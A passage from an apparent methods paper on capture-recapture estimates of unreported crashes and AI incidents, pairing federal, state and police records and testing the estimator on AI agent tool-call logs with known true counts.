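Researchers can match a few fatal crashes by hand, but matching thousands of minor crashes this way would not be practical. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe an investigation that identified the three crashes and ask how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

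### Which pair of lists to use

California's collision reports are easier to match. The form reproduced in *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) has a field for the full date, and *Crash Themes in Automated Vehicles* (2020) lists the manufacturer, the model and whether the vehicle was driving itself among the recorded details. But the company fills in both this form and the federal one, so a crash it overlooks will be missing from both lists, as with the two state AI laws. California's requirement applies to companies testing vehicles, so it may not cover every vehicle in commercial service.

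Police records are better to pair with the federal list because someone outside the company writes them, but they also cover only some crashes. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 separate incidents, and excluded those that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual control. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police.

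This case is similar to the frontier-developer example. The overlap with police records would show how well the federal list covers fairly serious crashes, which companies probably notice more reliably than scratched bumpers. The analyst should therefore estimate only the number of police-reportable crashes. The current federal order makes this easier because its $1,000 damage threshold resembles the one many states use for police reports.

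Pairing police records with manufacturer reports would work best for robotaxis, since a police officer can see the company's name on the car. For Level 2 systems, the police would have to record whether the system was engaged, and often only the driver knows. A driver who doesn't tell the police may not tell the manufacturer either, so the crash could be missing from both lists for the same reason. The method is therefore weakest for the vehicles whose crashes are most likely to go unreported.

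### Operator, city and software version

An incident's chance of appearing on the federal list almost certainly depends on the vehicle's maker or operator, because companies differ so much in how much data their vehicles send back. Maker or operator would be an active covariate if the other list also covered some companies better than others. If both lists covered the same companies better, the undivided estimate would be too low, as in section 4.

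City and operator would probably also affect whether a crash appears in police records. Teoh and colleagues judged 33 percent of the crashes in Phoenix to be possibly police-reportable, compared with 13 percent in Los Angeles. The figure was 35 percent for the robotaxi company Cruise and 18 to 19 percent for others. They based these judgements on written descriptions rather than police files, but the differences are a good reason to keep both covariates in the model.

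Software version is available for at least one operator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* sorted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities into three software versions, after correcting variant spellings. But a company may ask to keep three fields confidential: the software version, the description, and whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions. If a company always keeps the version confidential, the analyst has no versions for its crashes and cannot fill them in from other companies' software.

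A police officer is unlikely to know the version. If only the federal list records it, an analyst can use the version to divide the estimated total but not to change that total, as section 3 showed. The analyst could add the version to the police records by finding out when each car received each version, but only the company has that information.

Calculating a crash rate for each version requires mileage as well as a reliable crash count. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) notes that the federal order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which is why so many studies are about it.

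### What regulators would have to release

The simplest solution is for NHTSA to link the records itself. It receives the full vehicle number and exact date, and could match them, without publishing either, to state police files that record the same details. For each operator, city and software version, an analyst needs only three counts: crashes in both lists, in the federal list only and in the police list only. NHTSA should also report how many matches it found when it checked a sample by hand. If it withholds small counts to protect privacy, as statistical agencies often do, it will hide the overlaps on which the estimate depends, so it would be better to use broader categories than to leave counts blank.

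To link the lists, outsiders need the day, time and location of each crash, and preferably the police report number. The "Same Incident ID" in the public files only connects reports within the federal list. Teoh and colleagues add that it identifies an incident for each reporting company and should instead identify the crash itself. They also ask for the police's injury scale and crash types, a record of who or what was driving just before impact, and monthly mileage by location. They want these changes to compare crash rates, but the same fields would let an analyst apply one definition to both lists.

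Regulators would also have to keep some duplicate reports. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash because the extra reports were of little use to investigators and sometimes confused them. Capture-recapture lost little in this case, because many of the duplicates came from Cruise and its owner, General Motors, or from Waymo and the contractor that employed its test drivers, and such pairs are hardly independent.

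Aviation shows why reports from different sources are worth keeping. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the regulator's database and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had also reported. If the regulator had deleted those overlapping reports as duplicates, nobody could have seen how far the sources overlapped.

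The AI laws are new enough that their reporting forms can still include the fields needed for linkage from the start. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system and a way to hold providers accountable, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft includes a reporting template. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls for developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can find the cause of an incident. Linkage needs simpler information: when the harm began, which system and version caused it, who deployed it and in which sector, how the company found out, and the reference number of any other report on the same incident. With those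 fields, the AI Office could match its file to the public databases and publish the three counts for each sector without naming any company.

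## Logs of AI agents: a test in which the true count is known

Nobody can compare an estimate of missing AI incidents with the true number. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) makes this comparison for something easier to count, the actions of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools). The lists are logs, and the cases are tool calls that change something in the agent's environment or send data out of it. A separate ledger recorded every action, and none of the estimates used it.

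The logged actions differ from incidents. Most were routine steps in working through queues of tickets, and software recorded them rather than journalists or people making complaints. The live study also used only one test rig on one laptop. We can't infer the accuracy of an incident count from its results, but the reasons the estimates worked or failed are relevant to incidents too.

### Three logs and an outage

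In the live study, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions of about 14 actions each. Three lists recorded the actions:

- S, the programs' own records of the calls they made
- A, the access logs of the servers that received the calls
- E, the end state, meaning what the environment looked like afterwards and which messages had gone out

S and A are both telemetry, and each passes through a relay on its way to storage. In each of the 300 runs of the main condition, Theodoro stopped both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. A run took about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. The end state does not pass through the relays, but it misses the actions whose effects a later action overwrote or reversed, about 40 percent of the total.

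Because S and A fail together, Theodoro's main estimate combines them into one list and compares it with E. In the bracket notation, the model is [SA][E]. Adding up the 277 runs that Theodoro analysed, 9,223 actions were in the end state only, 30,323 in telemetry only and 46,294 in both:

9,223 × 30,323 / 46,294 = 6,041

According to the ledger, 6,252 actions were in none of the three logs, so the pooled estimate is about 3 percent too low. Estimates for single runs were less accurate. On average, a run had about 23 actions that were in no log, and the estimate was off by a median of 3.9.

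The 95 percent interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs, or 97 percent. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs before looking at any estimates, mostly because calls ran late when the laptop went to sleep or was low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300, just under the target of 90 percent. That is probably too harsh, since 20 of the 23 left complete records and the interval contained the true count in 19 of those. The overlap between runs is a more serious concern. Each run drew 24 sessions from a pool of only 72, so the 277 runs provide less evidence than 277 independent tests would. Theodoro tried to estimate how much less, but the result was too imprecise to tell.

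### Without the end state

The table compares several estimates for the same 277 runs. An interval with no upper limit counts as containing the true count unless its lower limit is higher than the true count.

| Estimate | Runs whose interval contains the true count | No upper limit | Median width, in actions | Mean error, in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and end state, widened interval | 269 | 0 | 32.0 | −0.5 |
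| Telemetry and end state, ordinary interval | 250 | 0 | 23.9 | −0.7 |
| Links between logs chosen by fit, widened interval | 262 | 2 | 32.0 | −0.1 |
| Links between logs chosen by fit, ordinary interval | 237 | 2 | 23.0 | −0.1 |
| Stratified | 255 | 10 | 26.0 | +0.6 |
| The two telemetry logs only | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | −54.3 |
| Number of actions in any log | 2 | – | – | −22.6 |

With the two telemetry logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 runs. S missed 19 percent of the actions and A missed 30 percent. If the losses had been independent, about 6 percent of the actions would have been missing from both logs, but 17 percent were. That is about 56 actions per run, and the estimate added fewer than two. This estimate also had the narrowest intervals in the table, so it would have looked the most precise to someone who saw only the output.

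The outage is a covariate. Whether a relay was down when an action took place affects both S and A, which creates a short path between them. Stratifying by the outage would not help, even though an analyst might well know when it began and ended. The access log receives nothing during the outage, so the two-list formula gives zero divided by zero, as it did in section 7 for companies that no reporting law covers. Only a list that does not depend on the relays has information about that stratum.

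Once the end state is included, the analyst no longer needs to know about the outage. The outage is linked to S and A, which already share a bracket, and not to E, so it is passive under the rules of van der Heijden and colleagues, like the covariate in model M17 from section 5. The same would be true of anything else that made the telemetry logs fail together, provided it was unrelated to what the end state shows.

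### When losses depend on the kind of action

That proviso carries most of the weight. Let L be the number of actions missing from both telemetry logs, v the share of them that the end state shows, and w the share that it shows of all other actions. The formula estimates the number in no log as L × v × (1 − w) / w, while the true number is L × (1 − v). Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

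error = L × (v − w) / w

In the live study, v was 59.6 percent and w was 60.4 percent, so the error was small, partly because of the study's design. The end state showed 44 percent of the actions in the first fifth of a session and 81 percent of those in the last fifth, probably because later actions had less time to be overwritten, so an action's place in its session is linked to E. Theodoro staggered the session starts over 100 seconds, so the outage hit each session at a different stage, and place had little connection with the telemetry losses. If the outage had removed exactly the first fifth of every session, place would have been an active covariate and the estimate would have been too low by about a third of the actions lost, while losing the last fifth would have made it too high by 44 percent of them.

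Theodoro tested the assumption more directly in simulations. Live agents worked through queues of tickets, and three complete logs recorded their work: the agent's own trace, the log of a gateway that the calls passed through, and the end state. Theodoro then deleted log entries at random and estimated the total thousands of times, with a log-linear model that allowed for dependence between any two logs but not for a three-way interaction. Coverage, the share of 95 percent intervals that contain the true count, was 0.952 when entries disappeared one by one.

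When loss was 1.2 times as high for operations that cannot be seen in the end state, coverage fell to 0.187 with one set of random draws and 0.254 with another. The intervals were only slightly wider, averaging 45.5 actions in the second set compared with 38.9 before.

A simplified example shows why the output shows no sign of the error. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, of which the end state shows 600, and telemetry loses 20 percent of those and 24 percent of the other 400. Then 480 actions are in both lists, 304 are in telemetry only and 120 are in the end state only. The formula estimates that 120 × 304 / 480 = 76 actions are missing from both lists, but the true number is 96. A population of 980 actions, with 600 again shown in the end state and a uniform telemetry loss of 20 percent, would produce the same counts, so no test of fit could distinguish the two cases.

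The covariate here is the type of operation. It is linked to all three logs, so it is active, as in the maximal model of section 5. Unlike prominence in section 4, it is recorded, because the trace and the gateway log both show which tool the agent called. Stratifying by it would help only in part, because the analyst has three lists only for operations that the end state can show. The other operations appear only in the two telemetry logs, whose overlap gives a sound estimate only if they lose records independently. They didn't in the live rig, where both relays were down at once. Stratifying would still show the analyst which part of the total rested on those two logs.

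Larger differences in loss were easier to spot. When loss was 1.8 times as high for the hidden operations, coverage was back at 0.907, but the average interval was 1,903 actions wide, clearly too wide to be useful. A moderate difference is more likely to mislead because the estimate still looks normal. Counting the gaps in numbered records worked much better here, with a coverage of 0.952 at 1.2 times the loss, but this method can't be used for AI incidents because they have no serial numbers.

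### Loss rates shared within a session

In another simulation, each session had its own loss rate, which applied to all three of its logs. Some sessions were therefore recorded well in all three logs and others poorly. Coverage was 0.194, even though the average interval was 102 actions wide.

The session is then another active covariate linked to all three lists. The direction of the error is hard to predict. In section 5's example, with capture probabilities of 20 and 60 percent, the three-list formula gave a total that was too low. Now suppose that half of 1,000 actions are in sessions where each log catches 90 percent and the other half in sessions where each catches 60 percent. On average 32.5 actions are in no log, but the formula gives:

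472.5 × 52.5³ / 112.5³ = 48

So the three-list estimate can be too high even if all the lists favour the same cases. An analyst of AI incidents therefore cannot safely report it as a minimum by assuming that shared news coverage always makes estimates too low.

The logs don't record a session's loss rate, but they show which session an action belongs to. If losses are independent within a session, stratifying by session would remove the bias, but each session has too few actions for this to work in practice. With 14 per session, as in the live study, some sessions would have no overlap and the estimate would be infinite. It would be more practical to group sessions by something that predicts how well the logs recorded them, such as the machine they ran on, if that is known.

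In a related simulation where the end state could show every operation, widening the interval raised coverage only slightly, from 0.432 to 0.495 for one type of ticket queue and from 0.124 to 0.174 for the other.

### Widening the interval or splitting the data

Wider intervals do help when records disappear in blocks. In simulations where 12 consecutive actions went missing together, coverage was between 0.56 and 0.57 with the ordinary interval and 0.952 with the wider one. The estimate had no systematic error, but the ordinary interval was too narrow because its calculation assumes that each action goes missing independently.

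An ordinary interval contains every total whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Theodoro widens the interval by multiplying 1.92 by a factor φ, which measures how much the pattern of overlaps varies between sessions compared with what chance would produce. If the variation is no greater than chance, φ is 1 and the interval stays the same. The calculation cannot detect a problem that affects every session equally.

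In the live runs, widening the interval improved coverage more than stratifying did. For the estimate with links chosen by fit, the ordinary interval contained the true count in 237 runs and the widened one in 262, while the stratified estimate's interval contained it in 255. Ten of the stratified intervals had no upper limit, a problem van der Heijden and colleagues also had with 24 strata. Leaving out intervals with no upper limit, the stratified estimate still covered at least 245 of 267 runs (92 percent), compared with at most 237 of 275 (86 percent) for the ordinary interval without strata. In a harsher condition, where the relays failed separately and one of the two programs stopped for good, stratifying did worse, covering 40 of 51 runs compared with 44 without strata.

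Theodoro's article does not state what the stratified estimate splits by, so it is hard to learn much about covariates from this test. One natural choice would be the program that made the calls. The main estimate adds the two programs' counts together, so it would be biased if the programs differed both in the share of actions that telemetry lost and in the share visible in the end state. But the bias would probably be small. The end state missed 38 percent of actions in the sessions recorded from one model and 41 percent in those from the other. Even if telemetry lost 10 percent of one program's actions and 24 percent of the other's, the bias would be less than one action per run, according to the covariance formula in section 2.

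### Records matched by what they describe

The remaining failure came from record linkage. When Theodoro matched records by exact identifier, coverage was 0.948 for office tickets and 0.946 for infrastructure tickets. Matching by the effect of the action instead lowered coverage to 0.893 and 0.401. For office tickets, matching by effect at first appeared to meet the target of 0.90, with coverage of 0.940 on the random draws chosen in advance, but 30 new sets of draws showed that coverage was slightly below the target.

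Suppose an agent makes the same change to an order twice, and the trace records only the second change while the gateway log records only the first. Matching by effect would treat these two actions as one action recorded in both logs. Such false matches lower the estimate, whereas the missed matches in section 6 raise it. In section 1's example, 10 false matches would increase the overlap from 40 to 50 and reduce the estimate from 240 to 120 × 80 / 50 = 192.

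A false match makes the counts themselves wrong and doesn't change an action's chance of reaching a log, so it is not a covariate. False matches occur because some actions look identical. Not all of these actions can be found from the logs, since an action looks unique if no log recorded the others like it. Putting repeated actions in a separate stratum would confine the errors to that stratum without correcting them. In the live study, few actions were alike, and matching without identifiers gave the same 269 runs as matching with them.

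When the software added an identifier, coverage recovered to 0.946 for office tickets but only to 0.859 for infrastructure tickets, because the end state has no identifiers. The list that contributes the most independent information may also be the hardest to link. Duplicates also reduced coverage, which fell to 0.094 when a twentieth of the entries in each log appeared twice.

### Choosing another list for incidents

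Based on the average losses in the live study, the odds ratio between the two telemetry logs was roughly 40, where independence would give 1. Between telemetry and the end state, the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exactly right had a median of 1.04 and was between 0.83 and 1.29 in half of the runs. For comparison, the prominent and obscure incidents in section 4 produced a ratio of 8.84.

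This supports section 6's point that an analyst with several databases of news stories gains more from a list that records incidents differently. The closest equivalent of the end state would be a record of consequences, such as insurance claims or hospital injury records, which someone then checks for AI involvement. These records exist whether or not a journalist reported the incident.

But a different mechanism is not enough, because insurance claims leave out harms that a company quickly put right, and journalists probably report fewer of those too. Whether the harm was reversed would then be an active covariate, much like whether the end state could show an operation, and the estimate would be too low. If the news database and the claims both recorded reversals, the analyst could at least separate those cases. The width of the interval would not show whether this was necessary. In the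 eight live runs where Theodoro's interval missed the true count, its median width was 16 actions, half the usual width.

The safest second list is a random sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) describes this approach for a community where people can volunteer for a disease test. Volunteers are not typical, so health workers also test a random sample of residents. They choose the sample after voluntary testing has closed so that it cannot influence who volunteers. Because chance alone decides who is in the sample, the two-list formula is valid by design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls the sample an "anchor stream" and develops the method for populations of known size, such as a retirement community.

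A regulator with a register of AI deployments could investigate a random sample of them, although nobody can randomly sample unreported incidents directly. Suppose it investigates 100 of 1,000 deployments and finds 60 incidents, 12 of which are among the 120 in a news database. The two-list formula gives 120 × 60 / 12 = 600. The sample covered a tenth of the deployments, so multiplying its 60 incidents by ten also gives 600. If the investigators had overlooked half of the incidents at random, the formula would still give 600 but the multiplication would give only 300, and the gap would reveal the problem. If they had mostly overlooked incidents that journalists also missed, both figures would be too low.

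Sampling each sector separately would let the regulator estimate the count even in sectors that the press ignores, because it can scale up from the sample alone.
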